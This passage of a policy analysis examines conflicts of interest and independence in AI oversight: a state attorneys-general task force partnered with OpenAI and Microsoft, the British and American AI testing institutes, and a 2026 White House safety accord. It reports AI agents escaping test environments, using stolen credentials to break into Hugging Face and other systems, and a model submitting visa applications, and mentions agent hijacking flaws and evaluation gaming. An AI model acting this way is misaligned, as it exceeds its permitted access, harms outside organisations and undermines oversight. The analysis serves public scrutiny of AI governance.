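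Twelve days after the launch, the two men helped lead 36 attorneys general against a second attempt to block state AI laws, according to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition Opposing Potential Ban* (2025). In December President Trump signed an executive order against such laws. Jackson said the order "gets the sequence backward" because it tried to block state protections before Congress had passed its own.

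Later events support this part of the case. In September 2026, Jackson and 25 other attorneys general were still asking Congress to regulate the industry.

The organisers also expected that states could learn of problems early through regular contact with developers and take joint legal action more easily through a standing forum. Duffy reported that Jackson thought this distinguished the task force from a group of think tanks writing principles.

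The second benefit is a less convincing reason to include companies, because attorneys general were already good at acting together. Less than three months before the launch, Jackson and three colleagues had led 44 of them in a joint letter to AI companies. They worked through the century-old National Association of Attorneys General, without OpenAI or Microsoft as partners. The companies could instead contribute information, and the events of 2026 tested whether they would.

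### Enforcement against the partners

The 44 attorneys general sent that letter to the chief executives of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Microsoft, to express grave concerns about children's safety with chatbots, according to the National Association of Attorneys General's *Bipartisan Coalition of State Attorneys General Issues Letter to AI Industry Leaders* (2025). Jackson thus warned the two companies in August and announced a partnership with them in November.

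Forty-two attorneys general wrote to OpenAI, Microsoft and other companies in December 2025, asking for safety testing, recall procedures and clear warnings to consumers (Connecticut Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Tong Joins Bipartisan Coalition of 42 Attorneys General*, 2025). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's Office gave the companies until 16 January 2026, two days after the task force's first meeting, to commit to changes. So attorneys general had already set a deadline and listed the safeguards they wanted before the task force began to write its own.

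In June 2026, states went beyond sending letters. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman, alleging that they had concealed risks to children. It was the first state lawsuit against the company. Days later, news outlets reported that 42 attorneys general were investigating OpenAI. New York had served the company with a subpoena for documents about advertising, user data, minors and internal policies, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is under investigation by 42 state attorneys general* (2026). OpenAI said it took the concerns seriously and would "engage constructively" (ABA Journal's *State attorneys general open investigation into OpenAI, company says*).

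On 16 July Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, reported an attack by an unknown party. According to the Illinois Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General Raoul Calls on Congress to Protect Americans* (2026), OpenAI admitted within a week that its own AI agents had escaped a test environment and used stolen credentials to break in.

Fifteen states demanded transparency from OpenAI about the breach in August and told it to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show it could run them in a controlled way. Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's consumer-protection laws, according to *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (Alabama Attorney General's Office, 2026).

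There is no public sign that the task force gave anyone early warning of this incident or helped states investigate it. The states relied on powers they had before the task force existed. This weakens the information argument but doesn't refute it, because the companies might have shared other information in private, and the task force's stated priorities were closer to preventing consumer harm than to securing experimental models.

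On 14 October eight states filed separate but coordinated lawsuits against OpenAI in their own courts: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They want civil penalties, the deletion of data and orders that could halt advanced testing until OpenAI adopts specific safeguards. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, takes Arizona's complaint as a guide to the legal theories. Arizona alleges that OpenAI:

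- made false statements about safety, suitability for teenagers and human oversight;
- hid design features that foster dependence, such as flattery and a human-like manner;
- sold an addictive product without adequate testing or age checks;
- offered unreliable medical, legal and accounting advice;
- failed to secure its test environments and hid the resulting hacking incidents.

The task force was supposed to write safeguards on several of these matters. Microsoft received both letters, but the later investigations and lawsuits described here all concerned OpenAI.

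The partnership did not protect OpenAI from being sued. It is harder to tell whether it made any attorney general more lenient. North Carolina and Utah were not among the nine states that sued OpenAI, but 39 other states did not sue either. Outsiders also cannot check whether task force members were less likely to sue, because no public list of members seems to exist.

The conflict is also likely to grow as states pass laws on frontier models. California's attorney general can already seek up to $1 million per violation from a developer that breaks the state's 2025 frontier AI law. New York's attorney general will gain a similar power in January 2027, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeated violations, according to *AI Companies Are Funding the AGs Investigating Them* (Moore, 2026). In November 2026, New York's attorney general set up a unit to enforce state AI laws and investigate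 harms (StateScoop, *New York attorney general creates unit to oversee AI safety and enforcement*, 2026).

An attorney general who sits on the task force with OpenAI while investigating the company needs rules on whether investigators can use what it tells the forum, and on whether the attorney general must leave discussions of a safeguard that is at issue in a lawsuit. Neither the launch announcement nor the Alliance's page about the task force mentions any such rules. Without them, a careful company lawyer would advise executives not to tell the forum anything they wouldn't want to see in a legal complaint, which would defeat the purpose of having them there.

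### Who pays the Attorney General Alliance

The Alliance grew out of the Conference of Western Attorneys General, a regional group. States and companies both fund it. Each member state pays $18,000 a year, according to documents that The Daily Signal obtained from Maryland's attorney general. Dues totaled $470,000 in one year, according to an audit cited in CBS News' *Colorado Attorney General Phil Weiser attends lavish event in Hawaii*. Corporate sponsorships started at $10,000, and the Alliance's recruiting manual offered more access to companies that gave more. In 2022 the Alliance was seeking $50,000 sponsorships, according to Axios' *Group led by Colorado attorney general criticized for potential conflicts* (2022).

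The money helps pay for conferences and foreign trips. The Alliance said 26 attorneys general were going on a 2024 trip to France (ABC News' *About half of US state AGs went on France trip*).

The Alliance's best-known critic is Chris Toth, a former executive director of the National Association of Attorneys General. Toth wrote in his retirement letter that the Alliance was "overwhelmingly dependent on corporate and lobbyist money" and let attorneys general travel at the expense of entities they were investigating or suing, as KTOO's *Alaska's attorney general flew to South Africa and France* (2025) reported. Toth ran a competing organisation, so his criticism needs outside support, and the Alliance's own *Sponsorship* page provides some. It makes sponsorship a condition of taking part in the Alliance's meetings and events, and says the Alliance focuses on sponsors "and the resulting relationships".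 One law firm that attended Alliance events, including a trip to South Africa, advertised them as a chance to raise particular clients' concerns directly with attorneys general, according to Boa Informação's *Corporate interests pay for luxury foreign trips* (2025).

The Alliance responds that sponsors support the substantive work it does for attorneys general. It describes itself as a "unique environment" in which the public and private sectors can discuss policy. Some attorneys general who went to South Africa defended such trips as vital for learning about issues that affect their states.

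It is less clear whether OpenAI and Microsoft sponsor the Alliance. The announcement does not disclose any payment, what the task force costs, or who covers that cost. The Alliance's general sponsorship rule makes it plausible that both companies pay, but the Alliance may treat task force partners differently.

Gifts to the two parties' campaign committees for attorneys general, which are separate from the Alliance, are better documented. Moore found that OpenAI gave the Democratic committee $75,000 in April 2025 and $125,000 in March 2026, and gave the Republican committee $75,000 in May 2025. Microsoft gave the Democratic committee $52,500. Neither committee answered Moore's questions about the donations.

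OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife have also given $25 million to a political group that wants federal law to override state AI laws. The money was their own, but if the group succeeds, the task force could lose much of the authority it relies on.

There is no obvious sign that any of this money bought leniency. New York's Democratic attorney general was leading the investigation of OpenAI three months after the company's second gift to the Democratic committee. Colorado, whose attorney general Phil Weiser had led the Alliance in 2022, was also leading it. But hospitality and donations would be most likely to affect decisions not to open a case, or to settle one cheaply, and those decisions rarely leave a public trace.

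### Members and results by December 2026

At the launch, Jackson and Brown expected more states and AI companies to join. The announcement's subtitle mentioned "other leaders in AI industry", but the text named only OpenAI and Microsoft. In May 2026, the Attorney General Alliance's *AI Task Force* page named the two co-chairs and repeated the three tasks, but listed no other members or publications.

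The task force appears to have published no safeguards, report or membership list by early December 2026, more than a year after its launch. Its members may have continued to work privately, since they planned further meetings in January. But voluntary safeguards depend on publicity, because parents, journalists and juries cannot compare a chatbot with an unpublished standard.

Meanwhile, Jackson supported a much tougher plan in a September letter to Congress, which Utah did not sign. The 26 attorneys general who signed it asked for federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts, and for government-led responses to incidents, with public findings. They wanted the critical safety decisions to be made by people who were not under pressure to maximise profit.

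The announcement and the Alliance's page also name no ethics organisation or child-safety group. The task force is supposed to consult "experts, and stakeholders", which could include such groups. But this gives them no right to see what the companies submit or to object to a draft, both of which Ayres and Braithwaite would have given them.

The Alliance did include a non-profit when it launched a Partnership for Youth Online Safety. The two founding partners were the gaming company Roblox and the Center for Humane Technology, which campaigns against harmful technology design. The partnership had the same conflict of interest. PC Gamer's *Roblox, which is being sued by 3 US states for endangering children* pointed out that the Alliance praised Roblox for its readiness to work with policymakers while the three states were suing it. But the Center, which belonged to neither government nor the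 industry, was in a position to object.

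## British and American testing institutes that rely on company cooperation

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier models, sometimes before the public can use them. Neither can compel a company to hand over a model. American state attorneys general can demand a company's documents, but they have no laboratory for testing its products. The institutes were designed to work closely with companies without regulating them, but in 2026 the American institute lost much of its independence to politicians.

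Both have changed their names, in one case three times.

| Year | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Foundation Model Taskforce (April), Frontier AI Taskforce (September), AI Safety Institute (November) | AI Safety Institute (November) |
| 2025 | AI Security Institute (February) | Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (June) |
| 2026 | No change | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (by October) |

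### Britain's institute and its money

Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce with an initial £100 million. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* later justified such a body on the grounds that governments could regulate AI effectively only if they understood it better. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, so a minister can change its priorities without new legislation.

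Taxpayers fund the British institute, whose annual budget is about eight times the American institute's $10 million. It grew from dozens of staff to hundreds in about two years, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *CAIF Appoints First CEO*. In October 2026 the government promised it another £120 million.

The same announcement, HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), included £100 million for a separate AI Biosecurity Lab, which will also receive up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies' contribution could be twice the government's, although credits cost a company less to provide than their list price. The institute receives none of these credits, but the ministers who must decide what to do about its findings now have a flagship project that relies on two of the companies the institute tests.

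The British institute's name change from "Safety" to "Security" in 2025 narrowed its public purpose. Kyle (2025), then the technology secretary, told a parliamentary committee that the new name better reflected the institute's focus on serious risks such as chemical weapons, cyberattacks and child sexual abuse. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, from an American research group critical of large technology companies, interpreted the institute's new partnership with a Ministry of Defence laboratory as a turn towards defence. It warned that frontier models have weaknesses that can themselves endanger national security. The criticism also matters for the institute's independence, because a government that buys these models for its armed forces has reasons to want them to look safe.

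### Ian Hogarth's investments

Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, became chair of the taskforce in June 2023 and later chaired the institute. He owned shares in four companies whose business fell directly within the taskforce's scope: Anthropic, Stability AI, Conjecture and Lakera. The conflict of interest was unusual because Conjecture and Lakera worked on AI safety and security, and strict oversight that might hurt a model developer could help a firm that sells protection against dangerous models.

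The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK's AI Foundation Model Taskforce* announced that he would sell his personal holdings in both kinds of company. A later register, DSIT's *Ian Hogarth's declared outside interests*, gives the terms that he agreed with the department's top civil servant:

- He sold his shares in Anthropic, Conjecture and Lakera, and also in Faculty, a British AI company that the department considered out of scope.
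- He received the value the shares had in June 2023, whatever they were worth when he sold them.
- He arranged to make no personal gain from Stability AI, whose shares he had not sold.
- He stepped aside from purchasing decisions that involved companies in which he had a financial interest.
- He could not pass non-public information from the role to his outside interests.

Under the pricing rule, he would receive only what a stake was worth when he took office, so he could not profit from anything he did as chair. If a stake was worth £100,000 then and £400,000 when he sold it, he would receive £100,000 and the buyers would be £300,000 better off. The register does not name the buyers.

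These terms were much stricter than any Eric Schmidt is known to have accepted as chair of the NSCAI, but they still left a gap. Hogarth remained a general partner at Plural, a venture capital firm, and stepped aside only from its decisions about companies directly within the institute's scope. Someone who sees unreleased models learns which kinds of business AI is about to make obsolete. A ban on sharing that information cannot stop him from using it when he considers investing in, say, a software company.

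When the UK government appointed another investor to an AI role, it was stricter in one respect, requiring the investor to recuse themselves from every public purchasing decision, whether or not they had a stake in the bidder.

### Advisers and staff

In 2023, the taskforce's advisory board included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, senior British security officials and Paul Christiano, who had led a research team at OpenAI. The board had no member from a consumer or civil-rights group. *Cronyism AI Summit Edition 1* (2023), by the British campaign group The Citizens, objected to Christiano's links with OpenAI and asked how the government had chosen the members.

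A former job is a weaker conflict of interest than a shareholding, and Christiano had left that job to found a non-profit that studies how AI could go wrong. The campaigners' criticism of the rules was stronger, because the government's published statement on conflicts covered only Hogarth. Byline Times' *Outside the system* (2023) asked what applied to "the rest of the group". The taskforce's first progress report gave only a general assurance about appointments.

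Several of the institute's senior staff came from the companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, had worked at OpenAI, and Geoffrey Irving, its chief scientist, at Google DeepMind. Testing frontier models would be hard without such people. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) count recruitment among the institute's successes, even though the institute pays less than the private sector. In August 2026 Henry de Zoete, a technology entrepreneur and long-standing government adviser who had helped to set up the institute, became its director (UKTN, *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team*, 2026).

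Lower pay also gives staff a reason to leave. There seems to be no public count of how many go to AI companies. One senior strategist left in 2026 to run the Cooperative AI Foundation, a charity. Sunak, who founded the institute as prime minister, became a paid adviser to Anthropic and Microsoft in 2025, and Elizabeth Kelly, the American institute's first director, joined Anthropic the same year. Neither move proves that they favoured these companies in office, but junior testers can see that government work on AI can lead to a job with an AI company.

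### What happens when a company refuses

At the Bletchley Park summit in November 2023, leading AI companies agreed in principle that governments should be able to test their models before release. Politico reported in *Rishi Sunak promised to make AI safe. Big Tech's not playing ball* (2024) that most of them had still not given the British institute that access by April 2024.

Access later improved. A minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that the institute was one of only a handful of organisations given access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable, before their release, according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri credit the institute with finding dozens of vulnerabilities by testing unreleased models. They add that it has no legal power to make companies share these models and relies on the companies' goodwill.

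If a company refuses to let the institute test a model before release, the institute can't fine it or delay the release. It can ask again, and ministers can complain in public. Otherwise its staff must wait until the model is on sale and test it as any customer could. Such testing still has some value, but customers usually can't switch off a model's safeguards to see how it behaves without them, and the public is already exposed to any danger the testers find.

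Members of Parliament have repeatedly asked whether the government would move beyond voluntary testing. In March 2025 a minister pointed to planned legislation on the most powerful systems (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). Asked that October about giving the institute binding powers, another minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI at the point where people use it (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute*, 2025). By April 2026 members were asking whether dangerous systems should need an independent assessment before anyone develops them. The government replied that the institute's role was to build an evidence base (Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). Britain therefore still had no government backstop for voluntary testing.

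Governments can also cut off access. In the same Lords debate, another speaker complained that President Trump had given Anthropic less than 90 minutes to make Mythos and Fable unavailable to anyone who was not a US citizen. On its face, the order covered British testers. Anthropic withdrew the models and restored them on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). A British law compelling access might not have helped, since Anthropic was obeying an American order.

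### What Britain's institute publishes

The AI Security Institute publishes research on what models can do. One study found that recent open-weight models, which anyone can download, matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. Another study, on how AI persuades people, appeared in *Science*. The institute also releases testing software, which safety non-profits abroad use.

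The public can learn about trends from such work, but a customer who wants to know whether a particular company ignored a warning needs the findings about that company's model and a record of its response. The institute also has a research agreement with Google DeepMind, one of the developers it examines. The agreement gives the institute expertise, but also another relationship to protect.

The institute has nevertheless given the government warnings that the industry would not welcome. On 29 November 2026 the AI Security Institute (2026) wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham, who released the letter the next day. The institute warned that companies were using AI to build their next models and that this appeared to be speeding up development. Burnham read this passage to a parliamentary committee, and Byrne (2026) published it in *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*. Current safety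 methods had "significant limitations", and there was no reliable proof that they would work for more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

This is good evidence that dependence on companies has not stopped the institute from speaking about the largest questions. It is weaker evidence that the institute would speak as openly about an individual company, because a warning about the whole industry gives no single firm much reason to retaliate. Publication was also Burnham's choice.

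Parliament's access has been uneven. The Lords Communications and Digital Committee's *Corrected oral evidence* (2023) records that Hogarth answered its questions in public three months after his appointment. Another witness was the head of public policy at Stability AI, in which Hogarth had invested. In September 2026 the Business and Trade Committee (2026) complained to de Zoete that its request for a meeting had gone unconfirmed for almost two months. He had only just become director, which may explain part of the delay. The delay still matters because the institute cannot be sued for a bad test and most of its tests are secret, so it is held accountable largely by parliamentary committees.

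### The American testing agreements

The American institute began inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a scientific agency of the Commerce Department. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* reports that it had about a dozen staff in 2024. In August 2024, it signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to their major new models before and after release. It planned to suggest safety improvements to the companies and to work with its British counterpart. In May 2026, Google, Microsoft and xAI agreed to give the government early access, according to DIGITIMES's *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026).

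The Trump administration kept the voluntary agreements but changed the institute's purpose. The US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) described the renamed institute, CAISI, as "pro-innovation". Carvao (2025), a technology policy researcher at Harvard, found the statement somewhat contradictory, because Lutnick said the centre would ensure that companies met national security standards but also promised that standards would not limit them.

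The centre's current mandate, set out in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, makes it "industry's primary point of contact" in the federal government. Its staff test commercial models for demonstrable risks, such as help with cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons. They are also supposed to compare American models with those of adversaries and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology abroad.

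An elected government can choose to promote its industry, and doing so openly is not capture as Wei and colleagues define it. But it puts two of the centre's jobs in conflict. If the centre found a serious flaw in an American model, a foreign regulator could cite the finding to justify the kind of rule the centre is supposed to oppose.

### The NIST consortium

NIST also ran a consortium through which outside organisations could contribute to the institute's work. NIST invited applications in November 2023, and the organisations it accepted signed a cooperative research agreement. The members included the large AI companies, universities and non-profits. EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute*, an online reference page, put the membership at more than 280 by December 2024.

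Members joined working groups on managing the risks of generative AI, identifying AI-made content, measuring capabilities, attacking models to find weaknesses, and safety and security. They were to supply expertise and help NIST draft guidelines. They did not test companies' unreleased models, and membership did not entitle non-profits to see the findings of the institute's testers.

Open recruitment made the consortium much broader than the Homeland Security board, where a cabinet secretary picked 22 people. But broad membership does not give each member equal influence. A large company can pay specialists to attend every working group, while a small charity may struggle to send one person to a single group.

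The consortium had little protection when the administration changed. In March 2025, Wired reported that NIST had revised its agreement with members, removing references to AI safety, responsible AI and fairness and asking them to prioritise reducing ideological bias (*Under Trump, AI Scientists Are Told to Remove 'Ideological Bias' From Powerful Models*). NIST's current page about CAISI does not mention the consortium, and there is little public record of what the working groups achieved.

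### The White House takes a larger role

The Associated Press investigated CAISSI in November 2026 and found that the centre had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research (*Staff at the US center for AI safety*, ABC News, 2026). Two former officials, speaking anonymously, said staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Formally, the centre was still an independent division of the Commerce Department.

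The anonymous account fits earlier reporting. In October the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to a report by The Information cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). They would answer to the president's science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. This is plausible because the White House was making the main decisions about AI, and an informal reporting line might get test results to the right people sooner.

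The centre's leadership was already unstable. A director lost the job within days of starting in April 2026, and the successor resigned after a few months. The head of NIST then ran the centre as acting director. Someone in that position can do the work well but has another agency to run and is less likely to resist a request from the White House.

The order to stop public reports on leading models' capabilities came by early June, according to DIGITIMES, which relied on The Wall Street Journal. Yet NIST's page lists an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released on 16 June. The order may not have covered foreign models, or officials may have made exceptions. If the centre publicly criticises only foreign models, readers will have trouble telling its science from trade policy.

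The government also kept the rules for testing secret. In June the president had ordered a voluntary framework under which companies could give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, according to Lawfare. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the administration completed the framework in August but had not released it by 10 September. The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued under FOIA and reached an agreement with the government that month. But the administration then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore could not check what the companies had agreed to, or what would happen if a model did badly.

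An institute needs to be independent of both companies and politicians, and it can be independent of one but not the other. No company paid for CAISSI's tests or chose its director, and OpenAI asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. The interference that the Associated Press described came from the centre's own government, and rules on shareholdings and recusal would not have prevented it.

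The two kinds of independence are still connected, because a company that cannot influence a tester can lobby the officials who oversee it. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might change or play down the centre's findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being close to the president could bring the centre prominence and perhaps a larger budget. If both happened, the better-funded centre would find more problems, but the public would hear about fewer of them.

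Britain has not had a comparable halt, but its institute has no stronger protection in law, and a minister could also tell it to stop publishing. A fixed term for the director and a legal duty to publish would give either institute some defence.

### Does a lack of power protect an institute from capture?

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* gives easier cooperation with companies as a reason to keep testing separate from regulation. Separation may also reduce the danger of capture, because a company has less to gain by winning over an institute that cannot fine it or block a product. The testers can still pass what they learn to agencies with regulatory powers.

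The companies' own accounts give this some support. In *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems* (2025), OpenAI described two new security flaws that the American centre had found in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its users. An attacker who combined them with another trick could take over the agent in about half of attempts. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Anthropic wrote in *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) that it redesigned its safeguards after government testers found a general way round them.

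These tests improved products that many people use, but the company and the tester wanted the same thing, because no developer wants strangers to hijack its software. A finding that would delay a profitable release is a harder test of cooperation, and no public account seems to describe one that caused a delay. *Understanding the First Wave* cites researchers who argue that developers can game safety evaluations, and that testing a model in isolation reveals little about its effects in a hospital or a bank.

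The reply to the case for separation is that companies gain leverage when access is voluntary. An invented example shows how this can affect even testers who care only about the public. Suppose that publishing a critical report would be worth 10 to the public. There is a one-in-four chance that the company would respond by withholding its next three models, and testing each of those would be worth 15. The expected loss is

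0.25 × 3 × 15 = 11.25,

so the institute does more good by keeping quiet. The company need not threaten anyone. If the chance of retaliation fell to one in five, the loss would be 9 and the institute should publish.

No company is publicly known to have cut off either institute because of a critical report. This offers only limited reassurance, since testers could avoid a dispute by softening their report. Companies also have reasons to keep cooperating. Those that refuse could lose government contracts or public trust, and some may see voluntary testing as a way to avoid compulsory rules. British ministers described the institute's work when members asked in Parliament about binding requirements, which is consistent with that hope but does not show that the institute caused the delay in legislation.

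The case for separation is an argument against letting testers decide which models a company may sell, and it still holds if companies cannot refuse testers access. A law could give an institute a right of access, with penalties for refusal, and leave release decisions to another agency. In the example, the chance of losing access would then fall close to zero, and the institute could publish.

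## The White House task force and its 2026 accord with six companies

In the autumn of 2026, while CAISSI was losing its independence, the White House asked AI companies to arrange their own checks. On 29 September, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed a voluntary safety accord. On 4 October, Trump announced a task force of federal officials called the Super Intelligence Force. The task force and the companies agreed on the accord's first deadlines on 3 December. The accord relies on auditors whom the companies hire, whereas the testing institutes in Britain and America use government staff.

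### Zuckerberg's draft

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, came up with the accord and circulated the draft, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea grew out of a conversation with Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, who sat next to Zuckerberg at a state dinner for China's president the week before. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia. Huang helped gather support from the other executives due to meet Trump for lunch.

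This account comes from anonymous sources, but Semafor and Politico both reported it, and Politico cited five people familiar with the meeting. Two of them said Huang and administration officials also helped shape the text.

Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Greg Brockman for OpenAI and Elon Musk for xAI, which is now part of SpaceX. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon came to the lunch, but their companies did not sign. Both companies build their own models and run data centres that other developers depend on, so the accord leaves out a large part of the industry.

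The executives on the NSCAI and the Homeland Security board advised officials, whereas Zuckerberg, the head of a regulated firm, apparently drafted the government's main safety agreement with the industry. That is a much clearer case of the agenda-setting that worried the experts Wei and colleagues interviewed, but it is still hard to call it capture in their sense. The accord has no penalties and at first had no timetable, which suited the companies. But Trump already opposed new AI rules and might have accepted equally weak terms without Zuckerberg's help.

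The companies also had a reason to want an agreement that autumn. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered other organisations' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar incidents, according to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026).

### Four layers of control

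The accord takes up one page, plus a page of signatures. It says that companies training and deploying frontier models should establish four layers of controls:

1. internal controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, including cyber, biological and chemical risks and unintended access to other systems;
2. an internal team that checks whether these controls work and whether the company fixes the problems it finds;
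3. an independent external auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls;
4. an independent committee of the board of directors that hears from the internal teams and the auditor, and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The fourth layer could matter a good deal, because executives would find it harder to dismiss a warning that also went straight to the board. On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, according to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026).

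The accord's four layers resemble the checks on American public companies' accounts: internal controls, internal auditors, an outside auditor and a board committee. For those companies, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which followed the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, requires independent directors to choose the outside auditor and set its pay. The auditor's opinion goes into the company's published annual report, and a public board inspects the audit firms. The AI accord has none of these safeguards.

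A board committee's independence also depends on how secure its members' seats are. Zuckerberg controls a majority of the shareholder votes at Meta, so he can replace a director who challenges him too strongly.

Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution. The accord created no new legal duties, although according to its text it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations. The signatories and some of the president's advisers disagreed about how much it had achieved. Amodei and Zuckerberg each called it a start, while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

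The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. This clause may prove the most valuable to them, because they had complained that antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, stopped them from coordinating on safety. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, thinks the clause looks like a soft antitrust waiver, but notes that officials could still threaten antitrust enforcement if the companies agreed to slow down. The protection is also weak because a presidential accord does not change the antitrust statutes, and state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can sue under them too.

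### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump named four officials to lead the task force:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, is its chair. With Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, he also runs a working group on the accord.
- Emil Michael, an undersecretary of defence and a vice-chair, is building a system through which companies will report incidents.
- Andrew Ferguson, a vice-chair, heads the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection and antitrust law.
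- Scott Kupor, also a vice-chair, became director of the Office of Personnel Management, the government's human-resources agency, in 2025.

The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. The members discussed no new laws or rules at the meeting, according to a White House account cited in Stan's *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026). They commissioned a report on AI risk from the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology. It will cover cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other technology with both civilian and military uses, and "model control and accountability".

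Companies deal with the task force but are not members of it. The task force said it would "engage with" frontier developers during its work (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). Having no company members avoids one problem of the Homeland Security board, where company chiefs held most of the seats. An executive who wants something from the task force has to ask an official, who is bound by federal ethics law.

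The public also probably has no right to attend the task force's meetings with the companies. The task force appears to consist of permanent federal employees, so the Federal Advisory Committee Act probably does not cover it. EPIC won its case against the NSCAI by arguing that the commissioners held temporary posts, but that argument would not apply to Clayton or Ferguson. The public could still request records under FOIA, subject to the usual exemptions for secrets and confidential business information.

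No civil-society group signed the accord or appears among the task force's leaders, and none is publicly known to have a formal role. By contrast, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the companies will communicate with officials through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. If so, Microsoft could help run the channel for an accord it did not sign. A single channel would save time, but it could also let the companies agree on a common answer before officials heard about their differences.

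### The first incident

The task force's first case arose before it had a charter. A State Department spokesman told Semafor that an Anthropic model undergoing testing had submitted visa applications. In response, the task force took its first action, telling AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their products and fix it immediately, according to Gold (2026), in *Trump AI directive sparks questions*.

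The leaders warned companies that late reports, poor repairs and "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reported. Gold called this a rare effort by the Trump administration to exert more power over AI developers.

One developer's mistake led within days to an instruction that applied to every company. That is an advantage over the state attorneys general, who took weeks to respond to the attack on Hugging Face and did so with separate letters and subpoenas. But the developer's mistake led to no publicly known penalty, and the task force did not cite a federal law requiring companies to report such incidents. California's frontier AI law gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, but its definition covers grave events and would probably miss a stray visa application.

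The government also learned of this incident easily, because the model had applied to a government department. Michael's reporting system is meant to give the government early warning of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get round a model's safeguards). The system will have more difficulty with failures that only the developer can see, because a company might bring an investigation on itself by reporting promptly and might never be caught if it stayed silent.

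A company's incentive to report a failure depends on how likely the government is to discover it. Suppose that reporting does a company 2 units of harm through bad publicity and extra work, and that the penalty for concealment does 10. The company then gains by staying silent unless the chance of discovery is above one in five. The government can encourage reporting by raising the penalty for concealment or by promising leniency to companies that report. Aviation regulators have used leniency for decades. In the United States, pilots who report their own unintentional mistakes to a system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. A warning that failures "will not be tolerated" discourages reporting if companies read it as a threat to punish the failure itself, although the leaders' wording was about late reports and poor repairs.

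### The December deadlines

On 3 December, officials met representatives of the six companies and set dates for the accord's commitments. Clayton, his three vice-chairs and Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, attended. The table follows the White House statement as given in Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026).

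| Subject | Commitment by each company | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Internal safety team | Form a team to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor | Hire one | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline | 31 December 2026 |
| Technical controls | Have minimum internal standards in place | 31 January 2027 |
| Board review | Aim to have an independent committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

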